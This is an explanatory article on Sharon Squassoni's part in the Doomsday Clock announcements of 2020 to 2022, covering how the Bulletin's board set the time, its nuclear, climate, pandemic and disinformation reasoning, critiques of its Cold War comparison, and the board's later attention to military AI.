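# Sharon Squassoni and the Doomsday Clock announcements of 2020 to 2022

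## What is the Doomsday Clock, and what was Sharon Squassoni's role in it?

The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic clock whose midnight stands for a catastrophe that ends civilization. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a US nonprofit and magazine, has published it since 1947 and now announces its setting each January. In January 2020 the Bulletin moved the hand from two minutes to 100 seconds before midnight, closer than ever before, and left it there in 2021 and 2022.

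Sharon Squassoni, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation and arms control, sat on the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, the panel of experts that sets the clock's time. The astrophysicist Robert Rosner chaired the board for the 2020 and 2021 announcements, and Squassoni co-chaired it with the physicist Daniel Holz for the 2022 announcement. Accounts of the period often mistakenly describe her as the chair for all three.

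### The Clock since 1947

Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, the wartime US weapons program, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists at the University of Chicago in 1945. The Clock first appeared on its cover in 1947, when the Bulletin was changing from a newsletter into a magazine. The painter Martyl Langsdorf designed it, according to the Bulletin's *At doom's doorstep* (2022), the press release for the Clock's 75th anniversary. Each January, the Bulletin gives its reasons for the Clock's setting in a Clock statement. The 2020 statement, *It is 100 seconds to midnight*, explains that midnight represents apocalypse and the minutes before it evoke the countdown to zero of a nuclear explosion.

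The clock was first set at seven minutes to midnight. The Bulletin moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs. It then left the clock unchanged for seven years, and it made only occasional changes in the early decades. It moved the clock back after treaties, as in 1963, when it chose twelve minutes after the Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers. By 1984, when dialogue between Washington and Moscow had nearly stopped, the clock was at three minutes again.

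The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes. The Cold War was over, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut deployed strategic weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union took most of their long-range missiles and bombers off hair-trigger alert. Almost every move since then has been toward midnight. The clock was set to 14 minutes in 1995, nine in 1998 after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within three weeks of each other, seven in 2002 and five in 2007. It moved back to six minutes in 2010, when a successor to the 1991 treaty was nearly complete, but returned to five in 2012 and then moved to three in 2015, two and a half in 2017 and two in 2018.

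The 20-second move in January 2020 was therefore a small addition to a long advance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also began to give the time in seconds "to underscore the need for action", as it explained in its press release *IT IS NOW 100 SECONDS TO MIDNIGHT* (2020). The clock stayed at 100 seconds for three years, until the board moved it to 90 seconds in January 2023, as the Bulletin announced in *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight*.

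The dangers the clock reflects have changed too. For six decades the settings depended on nuclear weapons. The board added climate change to its assessment in 2007, and the Bulletin now also counts disruptive technologies, its category for new technologies that may cause large-scale harm. The two-minute settings of 1953 and 2018 therefore do not measure quite the same thing. The seconds also don't convert into a date or a probability. In *Doomsday Clock Reveals Time Is Ticking to Restore Civilization*, Erickson (2022), a writer for George Washington University's news site, reported Squassoni's view that the setting is a metaphor and serves as a warning, not a projection.

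### How the board sets the time

The Science and Security Board descends from the Bulletin's original board of directors, which a 2008 vote split into the present board and a separate Governing Board, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' web page *Science and Security Board*. The page lists setting the Clock first among the Science and Security Board's duties. Members also speak for the Bulletin to the press, advise its editors, keep the Governing Board informed about man-made threats, and look for new contributors. The chair also sits on the Governing Board but has no special power over the Clock, at least on paper, because the page assigns setting it to the Science and Security Board as a whole. This was still the case in June 2026, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026) announced the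 two new members.

The 2020 statement includes biographies of nineteen board members. Besides nuclear specialists such as Squassoni, the board then had several climate scientists, a public health executive, a retired Air Force major general and a staff writer from *The New Yorker*. Rachel Bronson, the Bulletin's president and chief executive, and Jerry Brown, the former governor of California and the Bulletin's executive chair, were also among the nineteen. Brown's office was different from Rosner's, though their titles are easy to confuse.

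The board meets twice a year, and its meeting for the January 2020 setting took place in Chicago in November 2019. Squassoni told Erickson that members ask whether the world is better off than it was a year earlier and where it stands "in the sweep of time". The second question lets the board choose a specific time, such as 100 seconds rather than ten minutes, by comparing the present with every earlier setting since 1947. With the first question alone, the board could decide only whether to move the clock nearer to midnight or further away.

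Squassoni said the clock is set by expert judgment, without an algorithm or measurement. Members discuss how to weigh developments such as a collapsed treaty and a rise in emissions against each other. The Bulletin's 2020 statement reports the result as a collective verdict, without a tally of votes, so an outsider cannot tell from the published text how Squassoni or any other member argued in November 2019.

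Before the Science and Security Board sets the time, it consults the Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent scientists and others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' annual report for 2020, *75 years and counting*, lists 30 sponsors, 13 of them Nobel laureates. Their chair was William Perry, a former US defense secretary. News reports tend to conflate the two boards. On the day of the 2020 announcement, the French news agency AFP's *'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2020) attributed the decision to panels of experts that included 13 Nobel laureates, but the laureates were sponsors, who only advised the Science and Security Board on its decision.

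Someone other than the chair writes the statement. In her preface to the 2020 statement, Bronson called John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, "the writer of this report" and credited him with giving the strongest possible form to the ideas that board members had discussed. The next year's statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021), which the Bulletin issued in the board's name, lists Mecklin as editor. According to the annual report, three board members, not including Squassoni, helped write the 2021 text: Asha George, a biodefense specialist; Susan Solomon, a climate scientist; and Steve Fetter, a professor of public policy who had worked on nuclear issues in government.

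So it would be a mistake to quote any sentence from these statements as hers. Given her expertise, she may well have shaped the nuclear passages, but that is a guess.

Even direct quotations from board members warrant some caution. At the January 2020 briefing, Rosner warned that information warfare was undermining "the public's ability to sort out what's true from what's patently false", according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Two years later Squassoni, by then co-chair, used almost the same phrase about the same threat. Most likely, the board had stock language that its chairs drew on.

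### Squassoni's career and offices

Squassoni came to the Clock from government and think tanks. She earned a bachelor's degree in political science from the State University of New York at Albany, then master's degrees in public management from the University of Maryland and in national security strategy from the National War College. In the 1990s and 2000s she worked for the US government at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which no longer exists, the State Department, and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress. She was at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, from 2007 through 2009. From 2010 through 2017 she ran the Proliferation Prevention Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also a Washington think tank, and in January 2018 she became a research professor at George Washington University.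 The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), a US science advocacy group, gave these dates when it announced on April 30, 2020 that she would direct its Global Security Program from June 1. By January 2022 she was again a research professor at George Washington, though the date of her return is uncertain.

Squassoni joined the Science and Security Board in 2014, according to Erickson. She soon became one of the people who represented it in public. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *3 Minutes to Midnight* (2016) noted that she was on the panel for that January's announcement.

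The Bulletin's 2020 and 2021 statements list Rosner as chair and Squassoni as an ordinary member. So does the annual report for 2020, which the Bulletin compiled after the January 2021 announcement. In its press release of January 20, 2022, the Bulletin introduced Squassoni as co-chair and captioned a photograph of Holz with "2022 co-chair".

The handover must have happened between those two documents, in 2021 or the first weeks of 2022, but the Bulletin gave no date in either. If the board kept to its usual calendar, it discussed the 2022 setting in the autumn of 2021. It is unclear whether Squassoni was co-chair by then, but she did speak as co-chair when the Bulletin announced the result.

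Squassoni and Holz were still co-chairs on December 1, 2022, when Spinazze (2022), writing for the Bulletin, quoted each of them welcoming a new member. The same notice included thanks to Rosner, whose term on the board had just ended, so he had evidently remained a member for a while after giving up the chair. By April 2024 the Bulletin listed Holz as sole chair, and Squassoni was no longer on the board. She therefore stopped being co-chair sometime in those sixteen months, but neither source gives the date. Her current position is also unconfirmed.

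### Who presented the announcements

Squassoni hardly appears in the Bulletin's own publicity for January 2020. The press release quotes Bronson, Brown, former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and former Irish president Mary Robinson. Ban and Robinson were members of The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. The Bulletin's annual report for 2019 features the same four people in its description of the event.

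Squassoni was there all the same, listed as a "member" of the board among the eight speakers in the Bulletin's advance notice to the press. The Canadian website The Silo republished the notice as *Doomsday Clock" Update Scheduled For Today In Washington, D.C* (2020). The list also included Rosner, the board's chair, and two other board members, the retired general Robert Latiff and Sivan Kartha, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute.

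An advance list shows only that the Bulletin expected her to speak. AFP's report from that day attributes the nuclear points to her, covering the loss of arms control treaties, Iran and North Korea. Much of this is close to the written statement, so a reporter could have taken it from there and added her name. But AFP also quoted her directly on a possible "complete collapse of the Iran nuclear deal", a phrase that does not appear in the statement's account of Iran. The quotation is good evidence, though weaker than a transcript, that she presented the nuclear section in person.

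The evidence suggests that Squassoni did not take part in the January 2021 announcement. Because of the pandemic, the Bulletin held its first virtual announcement on January 27, a week after President Biden's inauguration. According to the Bulletin's annual report, Bronson opened the program and asked Rosner and Suzet McKinney, the public health executive on the board, to reveal the Clock. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former president of Liberia, spoke next, followed by Hidehiko Yuzaki, the governor of Hiroshima Prefecture, and then Brown. George, Solomon and Fetter followed with remarks from their own fields. This account does not mention Squassoni, and the Bulletin did not quote her in that year's press release. She had a less visible connection to this announcement than to the other two. She was a board member when the board decided to leave the Clock unchanged, but nothing more specific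 is known about her role.

In January 2022 Squassoni became a principal voice in the announcement. Holz and McKinney unveiled the Clock, and the Bulletin's press release placed Squassoni directly after Bronson, ahead of four other board members, with a short explanation of why the hand had not moved. She also said the Clock was holding steady, "but steady is not good news", a line repeated by several organizations, including the University of Chicago and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security nonprofit. Those words are not in the press release, so they probably come from her remarks at the event.

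## Why was the Clock set at 100 seconds in 2020 and kept there in 2021 and 2022?

The Clock stayed at 100 seconds to midnight from January 2020 to January 2022, but the board's reasons changed each year. In 2020 the board moved the hand forward because governments were abandoning the agreements that had limited nuclear and climate dangers. In 2021 it thought the year's events might justify another move, but left the Clock unchanged because a new US president had promised to return to some of those agreements. In 2022 it saw some real progress, but also enough new trouble to offset it.

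### January 2020: governments abandon the treaties

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2020 statement, the board named nuclear war and climate change as the two existential threats, meaning dangers that could end civilization. It added that online disinformation made both harder to manage.

Much of its nuclear argument was about treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement that banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, had ended in 2019, and the United States and Russia were already competing to build such missiles again. New START, a 2010 treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons the two countries deploy, was due to expire in early 2021. Russia wanted to extend it, but the Trump administration kept suggesting it would not. Squassoni warned at the announcement that the limits of the past half century might be gone by the next year, AFP reported.

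The board thought the disputes with Iran and North Korea were, if anything, getting worse. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. In 2019 Iran responded by stockpiling more enriched uranium, enriching it further and installing better centrifuges. The deal was meant to keep Iran a year away from being able to build a nuclear weapon, and the board expected these steps to shorten that "breakout time". Talks between the United States and North Korea had made little progress since a summit in Hanoi, and Kim Jong Un was promising to demonstrate a new "strategic weapon".

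The board contrasted governments' climate promises with their actions. About 60 countries had committed to cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero, but they produced only 11 percent of global emissions. The United States had formalized its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord on limiting global warming, and Brazil had dismantled policies that protected the Amazon. Annual emissions were at a record high, and the world was on course to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel as the Paris goals allowed.

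This lack of improvement alone would explain leaving the hand at two minutes to midnight, where it had stood since 2018. To justify moving it 20 seconds closer, the board added that political leaders were dismantling or undermining the means they had used to manage these dangers, with no realistic plan to replace them. Losing these controls can put two countries in more danger even if their warhead numbers stay the same, because without inspections each side has to guess what the other is building. The board did not explain why this loss warranted a move of 20 seconds rather than ten or thirty.

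The board gave the new time as 100 seconds instead of one minute and 40 seconds. Bronson explained the switch to seconds with an analogy from American football, where play stops for a "two-minute warning" near the end of each half. After the break, teams make decisions differently because every second matters. She thought the world had entered such a period, with high danger and little margin for error. Counting in seconds also let the board make smaller moves, such as the one-second move in 2025, though it did not make the board's judgment more precise.

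### January 2021: bad events against new promises

COVID-19 killed 1.7 million people in 2020, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2021 statement, but the board did not consider it an existential threat and expected it to recede without destroying civilization. The pandemic still influenced the Clock decision because many governments had ignored scientific advice and failed to cooperate, which the board took as a "wake-up call" about how they would handle nuclear weapons and climate change.

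The pandemic is a better comparison for climate change than for nuclear war. Slowing a pandemic and slowing global warming both require governments to follow scientific advice for a long time and the public to go along with it. In a nuclear crisis, a handful of leaders might have only minutes to decide, and a country's record on masks or hospital beds is a poor guide to how well those leaders would do.

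The board also concluded, from direct evidence on nuclear weapons, that the potential for stumbling into nuclear war had increased in 2020. Several countries were developing missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a government that saw one coming might not know which it carried. Iran's breakout time had fallen from a year to several months.

The climate news was little better. Carbon dioxide emissions dropped by an estimated 17 percent early in the pandemic, but the total for 2020 was only 4 to 7 percent lower than in 2019. By the end of 2020, the G20 group of large economies had committed about $240 billion of stimulus spending to fossil fuel energy and $160 billion to clean energy.

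The board wrote that these events, taken alone, "might justify moving the clock closer to midnight". It weighed them against the election of Joe Biden, who accepted that climate change was a serious threat and favored international cooperation. His administration had announced that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement and had offered Russia a five-year extension of New START. Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on the extension on January 26, the day before the Clock announcement. The board decided that these steps had not yet achieved enough to move the hand back but were a reason not to move it forward.

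This was consistent with the board's reasoning in 2020. It had moved the Clock because leaders were abandoning agreements, and now the United States was returning to two of them. But most of what the board credited in January 2021 was still a promise. A year later Scott Sagan, a political scientist on the board, said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists press release for 2022 that "the Clock is not set by signs of good intentions", although in 2021 the board had set it partly by such signs.

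### January 2022: a "mixed threat environment"

By the next announcement, the new administration had kept both promises by rejoining the Paris Agreement and extending New START for five years. The board still kept the Clock at 100 seconds. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement for 2022, it described a "mixed threat environment" in which worsening trends offset the positive developments, and it found the world no safer than a year earlier.

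The nuclear section listed both positive and negative developments. The United States and Russia had set up two working groups on future arms control, and North Korea had not resumed testing nuclear weapons or intercontinental missiles. But China had started building silos for long-range missiles on a large scale, and Iran was adding to its uranium stockpile while efforts to revive the nuclear deal stalled. The board also noted how close the rioters at the US Capitol in January 2021 had come to Vice President Mike Pence and the backup equipment for ordering a nuclear launch, which travels with the vice president. It gave Ukraine one sentence, calling it a potential flashpoint and mentioning the Russian troops on its border.

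The board saw the gap between distant targets and immediate action as the main climate problem. At the UN climate talks in Glasgow, China and India had affirmed goals of net-zero emissions, but only by 2060 and 2070, respectively. Biden had pledged to halve US emissions by 2030, but it was unclear whether a closely divided Congress would pass the laws he needed. The world's energy-related emissions had risen nearly back to their 2019 peak.

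Biological threats had their own section for the first time in these three statements. The board thought COVID-19 was far from a worst case. Plans to distribute vaccines around the world had "essentially collapsed", which left poorer countries largely unprotected and made it easier for new variants to spread. More laboratories were handling dangerous pathogens, and some had accidentally released them. The US State Department had declared that Russia and North Korea had active biological weapons programs, and the board wrote of a new biological arms race.

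As co-chair, Squassoni had to explain why it was still bad news that the Clock had not moved. She said that "steady is not good news" and that the world was stuck in a perilous moment that brought "neither stability nor security", according to NTI's *Doomsday Clock holds steady as global threats persist*. People could easily have taken a third year at the same setting as a sign that things had calmed down, and she was trying to prevent that.

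She went into more detail with Erickson, whose article appeared eight days after the announcement. She said the board left the Clock unchanged partly because it did not yet know how some important decisions would turn out. For example, the Biden administration had not finished its Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which each new US administration sets out its nuclear strategy. She was not hopeful about disarmament. The United States could soon be spending $60 billion a year on nuclear weapons, and governments that spend so much find it "really hard to decide to scrap them".

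Squassoni was more positive about vaccines than the statement was. More than four billion people had taken a COVID-19 vaccine, and she counted the vaccines' rapid development among the reasons the Clock had not moved closer to midnight. The statement put far more weight on the failure to share vaccines with poorer countries. The two views are compatible, since scientists had made the vaccines quickly and governments had distributed them badly.

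Squassoni's most surprising remark, for a nuclear specialist, was that a massive nuclear exchange that ended civilization was possible but highly unlikely. She expected a slow decline instead, caused mainly by climate change and public health crises. This view fits awkwardly with a symbol based on the countdown to an explosion. The nuclear danger would still be serious, because a country could use one or two weapons without starting an all-out war, and a very unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it would kill enough people. But her view is hard to reconcile with the board's boldest claim from 2020.

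### More dangerous than the Cold War?

The board claimed in 2020 that the international security situation was more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War, but the size of the nuclear arsenals suggests otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons between them when their arsenals peaked, according to The Nation's *Stumbling Toward Doomsday*. Governor Yuzaki of Hiroshima put the number left worldwide at more than 13,000 in *This is your COVID-19 wake-up call*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release for the 2021 announcement.

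The board conceded that its claim needed "serious explanation". In its Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement, it judged the threats of 2020 to be at least as dangerous as those of 2018 and 2019, when the Clock stood at two minutes to midnight, the same setting as from 1953. Because leaders were now also dismantling the means of controlling those threats, the board concluded that the hand had to move closer to midnight than two minutes.

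The weak point is the comparison between the 2018 and 1953 settings. If the board was too gloomy in 2018, it carried the mistake into 2020. Also, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023), the Bulletin's founding editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the Clock until his death in 1973, so the 1953 setting was his decision rather than a board's.

The argument about treaties is also limited, because it makes sense in comparison with the 1970s, when the superpowers were signing arms control agreements, but not with 1953, when they had none to lose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* describes the 1963 test ban as the first concrete progress in slowing the arms race.

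The science writer Tom Chivers (2020) made the strongest case against the comparison four days after the 2020 announcement, in *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*. He pointed to how close the Cold War had come to catastrophe. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. Its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough. But the group's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked them out of it. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at between one in three and even.

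Chivers also thought a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983 would have killed billions, while one with North Korea might kill tens of millions. The board could reply that it was adding climate change to the nuclear danger. Chivers accepted that warming would bring enormous hardship, but noted that the central estimates of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, did not point to human extinction.

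The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban crisis, as Wargowski noted in *Deja vu and nuclear roulette* (2022). Chivers did not fault the Bulletin for this, because the crisis was over within days and nobody outside knew about the submarine. The Clock next moved in 1963, back to twelve minutes. Bronson defended that move in an interview for The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'*, saying that by the time the Bulletin met to discuss the Clock, the crisis had so frightened both governments that they had begun serious arms control talks.

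That is a good defense of the 1963 setting, but it weakens the 2020 claim. If the Clock reflects how well governments are managing the danger over a year or more, it can miss the worst days. "Closest ever to midnight" then accurately describes the settings, but it doesn't mean that nuclear war was likelier in January 2020 than in October 1962. On the evidence the board offered, it probably wasn't. The board had a better case for its narrower claim that governments were losing their means of control. Chivers was too confident that the age of two huge, hostile nuclear powers confronting each other was over.

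### After the 2022 announcement

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, five weeks after the announcement. Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. On March 7 the board condemned the invasion in *Bulletin Science and Security Board condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) but did not move the Clock. "This is what 100 seconds to midnight looks like," it wrote. The board had long warned that nuclear weapons were most likely to be used when a conventional war escalated, and it saw the invasion as the kind of danger the January setting already reflected.

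In January 2023 the board moved the Clock to 90 seconds, largely because of the war in Ukraine. It kept the Clock there in 2024 and moved it to 89 seconds in 2025, saying that a move of even one second should be taken as a sign of extreme danger.

On January 27, 2026, the board set the Clock at 85 seconds, the closest to midnight yet. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), it blamed the major powers for becoming more aggressive and nationalistic, and cited fighting in Ukraine, South Asia and Iran in 2025 that involved nuclear-armed states. New START, whose extension had helped keep the Clock unchanged in 2021, was about to expire with nothing to replace it. The next announcement is expected in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

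## How did the statements treat information warfare, artificial intelligence and other technologies?

From 2020 to 2022 the board gave information warfare far more weight than any other new technology, because it thought online falsehoods made nuclear war and climate change harder to prevent. It gave AI one paragraph in 2020, did not mention it in 2021, and in 2022 discussed it only as a tool of Chinese surveillance. AI later became one of the board's main concerns.

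### Information warfare as a threat multiplier

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2020 statement, the board called "cyber-enabled information warfare", the use of the internet to spread false or manipulative messages for political ends, a "threat multiplier" because it weakened society's ability to respond to the two existential threats, nuclear war and climate change. For example, a lie about carbon dioxide may persuade voters to oppose cutting emissions.

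The board said that governments have always used propaganda, but the internet gives them cheap access to audiences all over the world. It said political leaders had added to the problem by dismissing unwelcome reports as fake news and insisting that their own falsehoods were true, which damaged trust in institutions that had kept society stable. The board expected deepfakes (fake audio and video recordings that it called "essentially undetectable as false") to make it even harder for citizens and officials to tell what was real.

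The board thought falsehoods could lead to disaster in two ways. If the public cannot agree on the facts, it cannot agree on a policy, and governments do too little about slow dangers such as climate change. Falsehoods could also cause a misunderstanding or provocation that starts a war. The board put both ideas in one sentence, but they need different evidence. A campaign has to mislead millions of people for years to block climate policy, whereas a forged recording might start a war by fooling only a few officials for an hour.

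The board had made most of this argument a year earlier in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), where it wrote that information warfare "aggravates" nuclear and climate dangers. It argued that a big enough change in quantity becomes a change in kind. The internet had greatly increased the volume and speed of information, and propagandists could now stay largely anonymous and tailor their messages to narrow groups. The 2020 statement added the term "threat multiplier" and the warning about deepfakes.

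Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University and a member of the board, was the most prominent advocate of this idea. He called the corruption of the information ecosystem a "force multiplier" in remarks reported by the technology news site CIO. In a June article for the Bulletin, Lin (2019) went further than the board by arguing that information warfare had become an existential threat in its own right. He repeated the point to a US House subcommittee in April 2021, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021).

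Lin used "existential" more broadly than most people do when they talk about nuclear war. He feared a "global information dystopia" in which democracies could no longer govern themselves by reason and evidence. That would be terrible, but people could survive it and perhaps recover. The board's claim was easier to defend, since a multiplier only has to make other dangers worse.

### The infodemic and the stolen-election lie

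In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement for 2021, the board used the pandemic as an example of the harm done by false information. It wrote that "online lying literally killed" in 2020. People had used the internet to promote false cures, play down the disease and turn face masks into a political issue. The board borrowed the World Health Organization's word "infodemic", which means an excess of true and false information that makes reliable guidance hard to find.

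The board blamed the confusion only partly on lying. Scientists knew little about the virus at first, doctors had to learn how best to use new treatments, and political leaders contradicted the institutions they should have been working with. Much of the public then followed its party instead of the science. The board warned that disinformation could do even more harm in a nuclear crisis, perhaps leading to a war that ended civilization, but it gave no example of such a crisis that disinformation had made worse.

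In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement for 2022, the board's main example of disinformation was the lie that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election. The board argued that this belief threatened future US elections and American democracy, and therefore the country's ability to lead efforts against existential risks. It supported the claim about elections much better than the claim about leadership. It also blamed disinformation for holding down COVID-19 vaccination rates, though it credited the Biden administration with bringing scientists back into policymaking.

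WTTW News' *Doomsday Clock Stands Still at 100 Seconds to Midnight* (2022) reported that Lin said at the announcement that "this is not a world governed by reason or reality". He complained that social media companies had hardly changed their behavior, a line that is also in the statement. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists press release, he argued that technology had helped create an environment in which no evidence or rational argument "can persuade true believers to change their minds".

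If Lin was right about true believers, the board's usual remedy of better facts would do little to persuade them. Falsehoods might not affect them much either, because their minds are already made up, so the greater danger would be to people who are still undecided.

Squassoni's concern was more practical. She said information warfare "subverts our ability to arrive at consensus on the solutions" (quoted in Ahmed, 2022, *Glimmers of hope, but Doomsday Clock stuck at 100 seconds to midnight*). She told Erickson that disagreement over basic facts made it harder to adopt policies against man-made threats, and that the political motives behind much misinformation added "another layer of complication". Unlike Lin, she did not call information warfare an existential threat in these remarks.

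### How strong is the multiplier?

Research on misinformation supports a weaker version of the board's claim. In *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA*, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) showed some people false posts about the vaccines and others accurate ones. The false posts lowered the share who would definitely take a vaccine by about six percentage points in each country. This is good evidence that falsehoods can change people's intentions, but the study doesn't measure how many people see such posts outside an experiment.

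Most people may see few outright falsehoods outside experiments. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments with data on what US users saw in early 2021. They estimated that unflagged posts raising doubts about vaccines reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much as posts fact-checkers had flagged as false, mainly because far more people saw the unflagged posts. Some of these were accurate news stories with misleading implications, such as a report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination.

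Foreign propaganda also has limited reach. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election and found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

These results best fit the board's frequent criticism of political leaders and partisan media, who have large audiences and can mislead them without deepfakes or foreign trolls. The board's emphasis on technology was less well supported. Billions of people had taken a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2022 despite the infodemic, and the board offered no evidence that online falsehoods had caused the treaty withdrawals that were a major reason it moved the Clock in 2020.

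Studies of voters and vaccines also cannot show whether a falsehood could trigger a nuclear war. Disinformation has accompanied at least one recent conflict between nuclear powers, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, where the board noted both disinformation campaigns and nuclear brinkmanship in its Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement for 2026. The two countries reached a ceasefire after 88 hours. The danger is plausible enough to prepare for, but nobody knows how large it is.

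### AI, biology, hypersonic weapons and space

The board wrote in 2020 that AI was advancing "at a frenzied pace". It repeated its 2019 concern about weapons that could kill without a human supervising the decision. It also said that armed forces were now using AI in their command and control systems, through which commanders receive information and give orders. The board wanted nuclear command and control to "remain firmly in the hands of human decision makers" because AI had known shortcomings and hackers could manipulate systems that used it.

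In 2019 the magazine staff of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported on two American experts who advocated using AI in US nuclear command and control, according to the Bulletin's annual report for that year. In January 2020 the board asked governments for talks on cyber warfare, hypersonic technology and the militarization of space, but none of the steps it recommended mentioned AI.

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and many can maneuver in flight. The board worried that a country under attack from them would have very little time to respond and might not know whether the warhead was nuclear. Several countries were testing or deploying weapons that could disable satellites by collision, laser or radio interference, and the United States had created the Space Force as a new military service. Armed forces use satellites to communicate and to detect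 missile launches, so an attack on them could make a small conflict much more dangerous.

These military technologies could all leave leaders with less time or worse information in a crisis. Biology posed a different kind of problem, as genetic engineering and synthetic biology (the design of new biological parts and organisms) had become cheaper and easier to obtain. Governments and companies were also collecting genetic and other health data that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Countries still disagreed about how to verify compliance with the treaty banning these weapons.

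In 2021 the board wrote about the infodemic and biological risk in its section on disruptive technologies, and the statement did not mention AI. It warned that countries might develop biological weapons while claiming to prepare for natural pandemics, and that attackers had seen how badly hospitals and supply chains coped with COVID-19. The board moved hypersonic weapons to the nuclear section, where it noted that the race to build them had led to calls for interceptors in space. It did not explain the omission of AI, which was probably due to its focus on the pandemic.

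The 2022 statement mentioned AI again, but only in a paragraph on Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Chinese authorities had reportedly tested AI and facial recognition systems on Uyghurs to detect their emotions, and China was developing standards for technology that could tell people apart by ethnic group. The board called this a threat to human rights "and, therefore, civilization as we know and practice it". The claim about human rights is convincing, but the claim about civilization is a stretch, because a government could use such tools to repress people for decades without causing the kind of catastrophe that midnight represents.

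The board gave more space to other technologies that year. It cited several major cyberattacks, including one on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company that paid a $4.4 million ransom. But the board also welcomed new US security measures and a rough agreement on cyber norms at the United Nations. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test, and the debris passed dangerously close to the International Space Station. The board thought that new methods in biology were developing faster than the rules for using them safely.

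None of Squassoni's reported remarks at these announcements dealt with AI, which is not very surprising, since she was a nuclear specialist and Lin usually spoke about digital technology. The closest she came was a general comment to Erickson that human ingenuity and technology had tremendous potential and needed a push "in the right direction". She may have discussed AI elsewhere, for example on Connecticut Public Radio's *Apocalypse When?* (2021), a program about the Clock on which she and Lin were the guests.

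### AI in the later statements

The board paid much more attention to AI after companies released powerful text generators. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board called the advance of generative AI the previous year's most significant development in disruptive technology, but noted that experts disagreed about whether AI could become an existential threat.

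The board was still cautious a year later. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), it called the idea that large language models could be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative", though it expected the dangers to grow with each generation of models. It argued that AI can physically harm people only through devices that act on the world or through human decisions. This is true but not very reassuring, because people keep connecting AI to devices and asking it for advice.

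The board was more worried about existing military uses of AI. Armed forces had used AI to help choose targets in Ukraine and reportedly in Gaza, and Russia planned to include it in nuclear command and control. The board also feared that AI would help terrorists or governments design biological weapons for which there were no countermeasures. It still called misinformation a threat multiplier, and thought AI was making false material easier to spread and harder to detect.

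By January 2026 the board was listing "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among its "apocalyptic dangers", alongside nuclear war and climate change. Two of the four actions it recommended in the main statement concerned AI. It wanted countries to reduce the chance that anyone would use AI to create biological threats, and the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control.

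### Who decides to launch?

The 2020 demand by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists board for human control is now widely accepted, at least in principle. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but he thought AI might become part of the systems that advise that person. In its technology section for 2026, the board warned that relying too heavily on "black-box systems", whose reasoning users cannot inspect, could be dangerous even with a human in charge. An officer with a few minutes to decide may have no way to check a computer's warning and may just accept it.

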